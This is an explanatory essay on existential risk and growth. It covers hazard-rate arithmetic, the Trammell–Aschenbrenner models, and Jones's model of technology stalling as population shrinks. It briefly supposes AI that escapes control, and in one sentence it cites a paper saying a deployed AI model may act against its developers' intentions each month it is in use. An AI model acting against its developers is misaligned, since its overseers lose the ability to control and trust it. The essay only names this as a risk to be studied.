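# Slower economic growth and prolonged exposure to existential risk

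## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another loss as complete and permanent. Researchers who study these risks worry mostly about human-made dangers, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes control. Technology makes all of these dangers possible, but it also produced the prosperity of the last two centuries. It may therefore seem that humanity could last longer by growing more slowly and giving up some wealth.

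Some economists think this trade-off is mostly an illusion. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in the magazine Works in Progress that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety, although people imagine the opposite. He compares humanity to a ship in a stormy ocean. If the ship stays where it is, a wave large enough to sink it will eventually hit, so the crew should head for shore as fast as it can. The comparison holds only if there is a shore and speed does not itself sink the ship, and much of the dispute is about those two assumptions.

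Aschenbrenner accepts that growth can be dangerous in the short run. In his model, faster growth raises the yearly risk at first and lowers the overall risk only after several hundred years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises this trade-off as bigger annual risks in exchange for fewer years of risk. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how yearly risks combine over a very long time.

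### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as immediate human extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of human welfare. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A war that killed half of humanity would not qualify as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but one that sent them back to the Stone Age for good would qualify under the paper's first draft (Aschenbrenner, 2019), which treats any event that permanently cuts the value of life to roughly zero as equivalent to extinction. That draft leaves out a slow, irreversible spread of authoritarian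 rule. A policy could therefore make the world "safer" in the narrow sense used in this literature and less safe in several others.

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The condition matters because a civilization can perish only once. Take a thousand identical civilizations, each with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. About one perishes in the first year. In the second year the same 0.1% applies to the 999 that remain, and so on, so the number of survivors shrinks by a constant proportion. For a hazard rate that varies over time, the probability of surviving to date T is

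S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

The integral adds up the hazard rate from now to T. Over all future time, this sum is the cumulative risk, X, and the survival probability is e^(−X). Cumulative risk is not a probability and can be larger than 1. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, a cumulative risk of 5 leaves less than 1%, and an infinite cumulative risk makes catastrophe certain.

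Here is what the formula gives for three hazard rates. The numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Years from now | Survival at a constant 0.1% a year | Survival at a constant 0.01% a year | Survival at 0.1% a year, halving every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 87% |
| 50,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 87% |

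A hazard of 0.1% a year is more or less tolerable over one lifetime, but over 5,000 years, roughly the span of written history, it leaves a civilization only a 0.7% chance of survival. Cutting the hazard to a tenth, as in the middle column, only delays this outcome, and the chance of survival falls to the same 0.7% after 50,000 years. In the right-hand column, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 0.14, because each century adds half as much risk as the century before.

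A long future requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero, not just stay low, and to fall fast enough that its sum over time stays finite. If the rate drops to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, it approaches zero, but its sum still grows without limit and the chance of survival still falls towards zero.

"Surviving for ever" is a mathematical convenience here. As Aschenbrenner explains, it means only that civilization does not destroy itself, though natural causes may still end it.

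### Why the debate concerns human-made risk

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated a ceiling on natural extinction risk from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high μ makes a long track record improbable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would make that record about a million times less likely than a negligible risk would, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would make it ten times less likely, so this ceiling is lower but less certain. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces the second ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year.

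Economists in this debate usually quote that last number, but it is only the likely bound, not the near-certain one. The same paper cites fossil estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, a slightly higher risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year. Survivorship could also bias the estimate, since only a species that has survived can look back and count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias several ways and found that it matters little unless scientific observers can emerge only after a long and nearly fixed wait, which they consider implausible. The order of magnitude looks solid. At 1 in 870,000 a year, natural causes would give humanity roughly a 0.1% chance of extinction over the next thousand years. The illustrative hazard of 0.1% a year is 870 times that annual rate.

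Human-made dangers have no such track record. Nuclear weapons have existed for only a tiny fraction of the past 200,000 years, so the absence of nuclear war over that time is no evidence about how dangerous they are. For a sense of scale, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. On those figures, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most conservative ceiling for natural risk, and more than 250 times the 1-in-870,000 figure. They admit that this estimate is far more speculative than their natural one. Still, even a very rough guess puts human-made risk far above natural risk. The models of growth and risk leave natural risk out, so from here on "the hazard rate" means the human-made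 hazard rate.

### The time of perils

Anyone who thinks the hazard is high today but still hopes for a long future must therefore believe that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote of the "hinge of history", and Toby Ord has since defended a similar view. According to Works in Progress, Sagan and Parfit reasoned that recent discoveries have given humanity immense power, and that descendants who survive this period will have better defences and will have spread through the galaxy, where no single disaster can reach them all.

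Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that authors have mostly just asserted that further technology will start to lower the hazard, and they credit the philosopher David Thorstad with pressing the point. They write that if technology has raised the hazard until now, expecting the relationship to reverse may seem naive.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, a high level of existential risk makes it less valuable to reduce that risk, which is the opposite of what most people expect. For example, a civilization that faces a constant hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average. If the risk fell to zero for the coming century and then returned to 0.1%, the average would rise to 1,100 years. That gain is worth having, but it is far smaller than the millions of years that enthusiasts have in mind. Surviving the present century makes a vast future likely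 only if later centuries are much safer.

Economists have proposed a mechanism that could end the perils, in which people pay more for safety as they grow richer, so the hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether faster growth reduces existential risk depends on where the risk comes from. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a certain state from the risk of moving to a new one. The first kind, called state risk, grows with the time spent exposed to it. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. A nuclear arsenal on alert is a human-made state risk.

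Transition risk (the entry's "step risk") comes from developing or introducing something new. In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give as examples a virology laboratory working at the frontier and the construction of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white and beneficial, but there may be a black one that destroys whoever draws it. The risk depends on the number of draws, so drawing the same balls more slowly postpones the black one without making it less likely to turn up. A civilization that stopped drawing altogether would never draw it.

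Stagnation would be safe if all risk were transition risk, but with state risk, a civilization that freezes its technology also freezes its hazard rate at the level it has reached. The left-hand column of the table shows the consequences, and the slides note that permanent stagnation at any positive hazard rate gives a long-run survival probability of zero. At a low enough hazard rate, though, the end could be many thousands of years away. A civilization that grows slowly, rather than not at all, may still reach safety after a longer exposure to risk.

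The EA Forum entry reasons that most existential risk today must come from transitions, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks go with transitions, while natural risks are typically state risks. This seems too quick, since human-made risks can also be state risks. The danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, came from weapons that already existed. Bostrom nevertheless judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book. This was a large part of why he regarded rapid progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. He and Aschenbrenner can therefore give opposite advice while using the same terms.

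In the models, the technology level, A, is the most that each person could consume if society gave up nothing for safety, and the growth rate, g, is the yearly proportional rise in A. Acceleration means moving faster through the same sequence of technology levels. Speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens would instead change the order in which technologies arrive, which Bostrom named differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that this may do more for safety than any change in the overall pace, but their claims concern only the pace.

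### From *The Limits to Growth* to a risk-minimizing growth rate

The idea that we should slow development to protect human survival is at least half a century old. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace it to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and see it again in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call to pause AI development. Economists who modelled the question tended to accept a trade-off between development and safety and ask how best to balance the two. Charles Jones, for instance, has treated risky innovation as Russian roulette, in which each round brings both benefits and a chance of death.

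Aschenbrenner challenged the trade-off in his September 2019 draft, written while he was a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He drew on work about how the value of life grows with income and on environmental economics, where Nancy Stokey had shown how pollution can rise and then fall as a country develops. He concluded that faster growth during a time of perils raises risk initially but improves the odds of long-run survival, and that even a short stagnation could do substantial harm. He also found, though summaries tend to omit it, that if risk climbs steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, no allocation of resources may be able to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

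A revised version followed in 2020, and Trammell later joined as co-author. Their December 2024 paper starts with a simpler model, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and then adds policy and transition risk. It concludes that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds enough danger.

In the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead ask which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The best growth rate may then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter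 takes the paper as a general argument for speed and recommends it to executives. That conclusion does not follow, because knowing that the safest growth rate is above zero does not tell anyone whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that rate.

### From fewer births to later safety

Population affects economic growth through research, because people make discoveries, and a world with fewer people will, other things equal, have fewer people making them. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, which follows earlier work by Jones in this respect, long-run growth in consumption per person is proportional to population growth. However, Aschenbrenner assumed that the population would keep growing forever. The 2024 paper drops the link to population and takes the growth of technology as given. Neither model includes a shrinking population, so the argument that falling birth rates endanger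 humanity has to combine parts of different models.

Together, they form a chain in which fewer people do less research, less research slows growth, and slower growth keeps civilization longer at dangerous levels of technology and delays the wealth and inventions that would make it safe. Each link could fail. Machines or better education might make up for missing researchers. The danger may come from the inventions themselves, in which case inventing more slowly is no worse than inventing quickly. Rich societies might not buy the safety they can afford. Delay might also be useful if laws, institutions and safety research improve over time, mostly independently of economic growth.

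## How a shrinking population slows technological progress

The argument that fewer births endanger humanity starts from a demographic forecast. Demographers measure fertility as the average number of children per woman. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women must have slightly more than two children each, on average, to replace their generation, and more where many children die young. In countries with low mortality, this replacement level is about 2.1. If fertility stays below it, each generation is smaller than the last and the population eventually shrinks exponentially.

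### How far the population could fall

The UN's *World Population Prospects* is the standard source of population projections. The 2024 edition, the latest listed on the UN's website, estimates an 80% chance that the world population will peak this century. Ten years earlier, the UN put that chance at about 30%. The central projection is that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slowly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

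Births since then suggest the peak may come sooner. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2007, and notes that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. Turkey shows a similar shortfall. The UN projected about 1,046,000 Turkish births for 2026, but Turkey's statistical office counted 895,374 in 2025, according to the newspaper Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*.

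The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is likely below replacement fertility as of 2026, for the first time, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They examined fertility trends in 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found 219 country-specific downward trends and none levelling off. They expect the population to peak in 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). That is three decades before the UN's date and close to the UN's low scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie.

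How the population changes in the centuries after its peak matters more for technology than when it peaks. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears extended the UN's central projection beyond 2100 by assuming that fertility in every country converges to a common level. Their main example is 1.66 children per woman, the American level in 2020. In that case, fewer than 30 billion people would ever be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

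Geruso and Spears do not predict a fertility rate of exactly 1.66. Annual births would fall below 20 million around 2240 if the rate were 1.2, the level of East Asia, and around 2495 if it were 1.8, roughly South America's level. The number of people yet to be born would be 20 or 30 billion in either case.

Geruso and Spears report an estimate by Raftery and Ševčíková that fertility has a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300, which would produce such a long decline. They also note that in 27 countries with reliable records, the average number of children born over a woman's life has at some point fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950, and it has not climbed back above 2 in any of them. Demographers also have a good forecasting record. In 1990 the UN projected 8.5 billion people for 2025 and missed by only 3.6%.

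This evidence is stronger for the present century than for later ones. Forecasting 35 years ahead is fairly easy because many of the parents are already alive, but nobody who will have children in 2250 has been born yet. The 27 countries also went through similar changes in contraception, education and work during the same few decades, so they are not 27 independent tests. Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere, which makes it hard to know what would stop it.

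The population could recover through religious or cultural groups with large families, which would eventually dominate it if their children also had large families. Geruso and Spears answer that many of these children leave the group and that fertility within such groups is falling too. They cite a simulation in which a high-fertility minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is very late by demographic standards, but less so when considering a hazard that persists for thousands of years.

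### Why progress depends on the number of researchers

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same one at once. Jones's example is the Pythagorean theorem, which remains available to everyone else however often a builder uses it to construct a right angle. Bread is different, because half as many people need half as much of it, and half as many bakers can supply it. If ideas were like bread, a smaller population would not obviously slow progress.

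Everyone can benefit from every discovery, so living standards depend on the total number of discoveries rather than the number per person. If the population halves and the share of researchers stays the same, people can still use everything that earlier generations discovered, but with half as many researchers, new ideas arrive at half the rate. Geruso and Spears add that a smaller world would have less room for specialists. They doubt that a much smaller economy could have developed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in time, although it could probably still make simpler products such as toasters.

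Technological progress seems to be getting harder, so the number of researchers matters more than it would if each discovery made the next one easier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher generates. The paper measures both factors in several industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

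Research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, according to a passage from the study quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. The number of researchers must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth constant. According to Stanford University's press release *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), the same growth takes 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier, whereas halving every 13 years implies only about a fivefold increase over that period. The larger figure fits the study's results for listed companies, where productivity fell by about 10% a year.

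Growth can continue as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset their falling productivity, as it did in the cases that Bloom and colleagues examined. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this point against a common reading of the study, that growth must stop. The danger arises when research gets harder and there are fewer people to do it.

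### The ceiling on technology

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what this combination does to growth. His model, written here in its simplest form, has one equation for technological progress:

(dA/dt) / A = α · N · A^(−b).

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level A. On the right, N is the number of researchers, α is a constant and b is the research difficulty. Jones takes b ≈ 3 from the case studies by Bloom and colleagues, so when technology doubles, the same number of researchers achieve an eighth of the previous growth rate. For simplicity, Jones assumes that everyone can have ideas while working, so N is the whole population. The result is the same if a constant share of people do research.

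To solve the equation, multiply both sides by A^b and add up over time. Let A₀, N₀ and g₀ be today's technology level, number of researchers and growth rate. Then

(A/A₀)^b = 1 + b · g₀ · R, where R = ∫ (N/N₀) dt.

R is the total amount of research done from today onward, measured in years of work by today's number of researchers. If the number of researchers stayed constant, R would reach 50 after 50 years, but if it doubled immediately, R would reach 50 after 25. The level of technology depends on this total, regardless of when people did the research.

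Now let the number of researchers shrink at a constant rate n, so that N = N₀e^(−nt). The total becomes R = (1 − e^(−nt))/n, which rises towards 1/n and never exceeds it. A research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will do only another 100 years' worth of research at today's pace, however long civilization lasts. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling:

A_max = A₀ · (1 + b·g₀/n)^(1/b).

Suppose that b = 3 and technology is now growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers shrinks by 0.5% a year, the ceiling is (1 + 6)^(1/3), or about 1.9 times today's level, and technology covers half the distance to it in about 85 years. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is (1 + 3)^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's level, and technology covers half the distance in about 50 years. Jones calls this outcome, in which living standards stagnate and the population vanishes,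 an "Empty Planet".

A constant population has no such ceiling. R then simply equals the number of years that have passed, so

A = A₀ · (1 + b·g₀·t)^(1/b),

and the growth rate is g₀/(1 + b·g₀·t). Growth that starts at 1% a year slows to 0.25% after a century and to about 0.03% after a thousand years. Technology nevertheless reaches 1.6 times today's level after the first century and 3.1 times after a millennium, and it keeps rising without limit. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3% a year. Much of the coming slowdown would therefore happen even if the population stopped growing and never shrank.

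Geruso and Spears's projections indicate which rates of decline are realistic. They give the years in which annual births would fall below 20 million and below 10 million, and the time between these dates is how long births take to halve. The table converts this halving time into a yearly rate of decline and applies the ceiling formula, again with b = 3 and g₀ = 1%.

| Long-run fertility, with a region or country near that level | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Approximate yearly decline | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level |
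|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (South America) | 2495 | 2660 | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| 1.66 (United States) | 2345 | 2445 | 0.7% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 (Europe) | 2275 | 2345 | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| 1.2 (East Asia) | 2240 | 2280 | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 (South Korea) | 2235 | 2270 | 2.0% | 1.4 |

The ceilings are close together. They apply from when the decline begins, which is still decades away. If the number of researchers stayed at today's level for 60 years and then shrank by 0.7% a year, the ceiling would be 1.9 times today's technology instead of 1.7.

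The loss also builds up slowly. If the population shrinks by 0.7% a year, technology after one century would be only about 8% below its level under a constant population. After three centuries the gap would be about 22%, and it would keep widening. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to growth over the next few decades, but it matters for survival if the hazard rate becomes very low only at a technology level above the ceiling.

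Jones also studied the more hopeful case in which research does not get harder at all (b = 0). There is still a ceiling, but it is higher, at e^(g₀/n) times today's level. That is 2.7 times today's level for a 1% decline and 7.4 times for a 0.5% decline. He also allowed for researchers who duplicate one another's work, which reduces the effect of losing some of them. With b = 2 and a moderate amount of duplication, the ceiling for a 1% decline rises from 1.6 to 1.9 times today's level.

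Jones thinks it is implausible that a shrinking population would keep getting richer just because each person inherits more machines and buildings. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year or less, while machines and buildings wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more, so the stock of capital would shrink along with the number of people who maintain it. Land does not wear out, so each person would have more of it, but Jones doubts that one person with a whole planet would be extremely rich.

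Forgetting could make matters worse. The model assumes that people never lose knowledge, but Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking world would eventually fall instead of levelling off. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, though he thought such cases had limited importance for the world as a whole. Digital storage probably makes forgetting less likely, at least while enough people can understand what is stored.

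A later recovery in births would remove the ceiling, but Jones found that waiting too long could prevent one. He modeled a society that chooses its birth rate to maximize the welfare of each generation, including the benefit of new ideas. If it started early enough, its population and wealth would grow again, but if it waited until technology was growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy would lead to a shrinking population. By then, there would be so much knowledge and so few people that one more person's ideas would make almost no difference. This threshold depends on the numbers Jones chose. In the simpler model above, a population decline of 0.7% a year would slow technological growth to 0.1% a year after about 140 years.

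### More researchers from fewer people

The formula concerns the amount of research people do, which could rise for a while even as the population falls if governments and firms employ a larger share of people in research. At a decline of 0.7% a year, the population halves every century, so the share would have to double every century to keep the number of researchers constant. This is a modest pace. For example, if one person in a thousand did research today, gradually raising the share to one in twenty would keep the number constant for more than five centuries.

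The share of people doing research cannot rise forever, though, and those who join later may be less suited to it than those who joined first. Better education also helps, since a well-trained researcher may do the work of several poorly trained ones, but nobody can spend an entire life in training. Both changes therefore raise the ceiling without removing it. Because research gets harder, even having ten times as many effective researchers at every future date would lift the ceiling only from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's level with a 1% decline.

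Poorer countries have the largest reserve of potential researchers. Jones observes that the relevant population is that of the countries where people produce new ideas. It can grow while the world population shrinks, as long as more countries join that group. UN-based figures in Sözcü put births in 2026 at 23 million in India and 7.7 million in Nigeria, compared with 8.6 million in China. If more Indian and Nigerian children got a good education and a chance to work in science, the number of researchers could rise for decades after the world population peaked.

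This reserve is also finite, and it may be smaller than older forecasts suggest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Still, it is large enough that the number of researchers need not fall this century, even if the world population does.

Jones mentions a stranger way to avoid stagnation, in which medicine reduces the death rate to zero. A population in which nobody dies cannot shrink, however few children it has. If its members kept doing research, knowledge could grow without limit.

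### Machines that do research

AI could weaken the link between population and progress much more than schools or universities can. Jones names it as one reason his model might fail to predict the future, since machines could produce enough ideas to keep living standards growing while the population declines. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to strengthen the incentive to invest in AI-driven automation. AI systems already write software and carry out some research tasks under human direction, but how far they weaken the link depends largely on what people would still have to do.

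Suppose research consists of many necessary tasks, and doing more of one cannot make up for doing less of another. If machines did 95% of the work at no cost, human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, and research would go 20 times as fast. For a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 3.9 times today's level, or to 6.7 times if machines did 99% of the work. There would still be a ceiling, because the last 1% of the work would depend on a shrinking number of people.

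Growing computing power could remove the ceiling if machines can compensate, even imperfectly, for missing people in every part of research. If 1% more computing power raises research output by 0.5% and 1% fewer researchers lowers it by 0.5%, then computing power growing by 1% a year exactly offsets a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year. If computing power grows any faster, the effective amount of research rises every year and the ceiling disappears, even though people still do part of the work.

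The main question is therefore whether some step in research will always need a human. Choosing which questions to study, running physical experiments and deciding whether to trust a result might. Machines also need chips, electricity and repairs. If a shrinking human workforce had to provide these, the number of machines would eventually shrink too. Population would stop mattering altogether only if machines could do every indispensable step of research and also build, power and maintain more machines.

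Postponing the ceiling would take far less. To offset a population decline of 0.7% a year, researchers would have to double their productivity every century, on top of any gains needed to keep up with harder research. AI that only assists researchers could plausibly make that possible for a long time. There is also time to develop it, since the world population will probably not peak before the 2050s and would then take about another century to halve at that rate.

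Geruso and Spears warn that humanity may be racing towards a technological superabundance, but "depopulation could win the race". They ask whether anyone should be confident that robotic wombs, synthetic nannies, and non-human minds that live and feel in people's place will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has spiralled downwards. Machines that help with research are easier to build, and early versions already exist. The warning applies more strongly to them if governments restrict AI research for a long time, or if a few essential tasks prove impossible to automate, because the number of people would then limit progress again.

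## Why time spent at a dangerous level of technology adds up

When technology advances more slowly, because of falling birth rates or for any other reason, civilization spends longer at each stage of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their 2024 paper with a model that shows why the extra time could be dangerous. In this model the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the technology level A, not on safety spending or the act of invention.

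"Technology" here includes both protective and destructive knowledge. At a given level, many people might be able to engineer a pathogen, but doctors might also be able to spot an unfamiliar disease early and vaccinate against it. The hazard rate at that level reflects the net effect. The next decade's inventions could raise or lower the hazard rate, and the model does not specify which. It assumes only that the rate never reaches zero and that technology keeps advancing without limit.

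### Counting risk by level instead of by year

A worker who has to walk through a contaminated hall can add up her radiation dose second by second or metre by metre. Her dose in each metre is the radiation level there multiplied by the time she takes to cross it. Walking faster therefore lowers her total dose, even though the contamination stays the same.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat cumulative risk in the same way. Let Ȧ be the speed of progress, meaning the amount by which A rises per year. Crossing a small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years. The hazard rate during that time is δ(A), so the step adds δ(A) · dA/Ȧ to cumulative risk. Adding up all the steps gives

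X = ∫₀^∞ δ(A_t) dt = ∫_{A₀}^∞ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

The left-hand integral runs over time and the right-hand one over technology levels, starting from today's level A₀. Speed appears only in the denominator on the right, so crossing any level twice as fast halves the risk at that level, however dangerous it is.

If technology grows at a constant rate g, then Ȧ = gA and the formula becomes

X = (1/g) · ∫_{A₀}^∞ δ(A)/A dA.

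The remaining integral does not depend on the growth rate. Halving growth therefore doubles cumulative risk, which squares the survival probability. A civilization with an 80% chance of surviving at 2% growth would have a 64% chance at 1% and a 41% chance at 0.5%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a present-day hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. If that rate stays constant, a civilization growing at 2% a year doubles its technology in about 35 years and faces a 3.4% chance of catastrophe along the way. At 1% growth, the doubling takes 69 years and the risk is 6.7%. At 0.5%, it takes 139 years and the risk is 13%. The slowest civilization faces almost four times the risk of the fastest in reaching the same level of technology.

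This example holds the hazard rate constant during the doubling. If the rate rose in proportion to technology instead, the three risks would be 4.9%, 9.5% and 18%. The risk would be higher at every growth rate, and slower growth would still be more dangerous.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI development, over months instead of centuries. An AI model may act against its developers' intentions in any month it is in use. Slower development means more months at each level of capability, and so more of this kind of risk.

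### Why faster growth can look like a mistake

Suppose civilization faces two dangerous stages. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the present stage, 0.3% a year in the next, and negligible after that. A slow civilization spends 50 years in each stage, a fast one spends 25, and a stagnant one never leaves the present stage.

| Years from now | Chance that the slow civilization has survived | Chance that the fast civilization has survived | Chance that the stagnant civilization has survived |
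|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 90% | 37% |

After 50 years, the fast civilization is about twice as likely as the slow one to have destroyed itself. But the slow civilization is about to enter its most dangerous stage, and it will stay there twice as long as the fast one. From about year 67 onward, the slow civilization is more likely to have destroyed itself. Anyone who compared the two only at year 50 would probably conclude that faster growth had been a mistake.

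In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner label this effect "Illusion of risky growth?" They also point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. In the example, someone who cares only about the next 50 years should prefer slow growth, while someone who cares about the next thousand should prefer fast growth. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that people who worry most about the distant future will be the most cautious about technology.

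Until year 200, the stagnant civilization is more likely to have survived than the slow one, because it never enters the stage with the higher hazard. A reader in the EA Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that if the risk is low today and a very high peak lies ahead, stagnation might be better than climbing towards the peak. If the present hazard in the example were lowered to 0.001% a year, the stagnant civilization would be more likely to have survived than the slow one for about 15,000 years. Few people would call that policy reckless, even though the civilization would still perish eventually.

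### Bursts, lasting accelerations and standstill

How a change of pace affects cumulative risk depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a burst of research brings some discoveries forward by five years, but research then slackens and later discoveries come when they would have anyway. Technology rises above its normal path for a few years and then rejoins it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a level effect. For each year it lasts, cumulative risk changes by the hazard rate at the higher level of technology minus the hazard rate at the normal one. If the higher level is more dangerous, the burst adds risk without making the safer future arrive any sooner.

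A temporary acceleration is different because civilization stays ahead of where it would have been. It crosses some range of technology levels faster than it otherwise would, then continues at the usual speed for each level, so it reaches every later level sooner. In the extreme case of a sudden jump, it skips the whole range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve and sliding the rest to the left. The hazard rate may rise sharply on the day of the jump, but only to a value it would have reached later anyway.

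The benefit of a temporary acceleration may be modest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a ten-year leap from today's hazard of 0.1%, in a simulation where the hazard is still rising by 2% a year and which includes safety spending later on. The leap lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, which raises the simulation's survival probability of 65% by about 0.7 percentage points. That may be worth a great deal to a civilization with a vast future, but achieving it takes ten years' worth of the whole world's progress.

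A permanent acceleration raises the speed at every level of technology from some point onwards. Like a temporary one, it lowers cumulative risk if the total was already finite. It can also make long-term survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose that the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology rises each year by 1% of today's level, without compounding, cumulative risk grows without limit. The chance of survival is 63% after 10,000 years and 40% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If technology instead follows the square of that path, it reaches four times today's level after a century rather than twice. Cumulative risk then never exceeds 0.1, and civilization has a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. The acceleration has to grow as technology advances, because merely doubling the speed at each level would halve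 the infinite total and leave it infinite.

At the opposite extreme, stagnation keeps technology at one level, so the time spent there and the cumulative risk both grow without end. The same happens if technology slowly approaches a ceiling, as in Jones's model of a shrinking population, because the hazard rate settles at the positive value it has at the ceiling.

The result is alarming, though, only if technology stops at a level that is already quite dangerous. At a risk of one in a million a year, a stagnant civilization would last a million years on average, and natural extinction could well come first.

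### Going back to 1924

If stagnation at today's level of technology is dangerous, returning to an earlier level may reduce the danger only temporarily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a large shock that puts the world back where it was in 1924. They grant that the hazard rate may have been much lower then, before nuclear weapons and modern biotechnology. But if technology started to advance again, people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialization and biological dangers of the past century a second time.

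In the formula, a civilization that collapsed and recovered would pass through the same levels of technology twice and face the risk at each level twice. If a century like the last one carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving ten repetitions would be 35%, and the chance of surviving 44 would be 1%. Civilization would therefore probably survive one reset, but repeated collapse and recovery would make catastrophe practically inevitable.

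In the model, the hazard depends only on the technology level, so it is the same each time civilization returns to that level. After a real collapse, the hazard could be lower because survivors remember what happened and avoid some of the old mistakes, or higher because they have fewer resources and weaker governments.

### If no safe level exists

The argument for faster growth assumes that a safer state can be reached. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that in this model the assumption is only a "blind hope".

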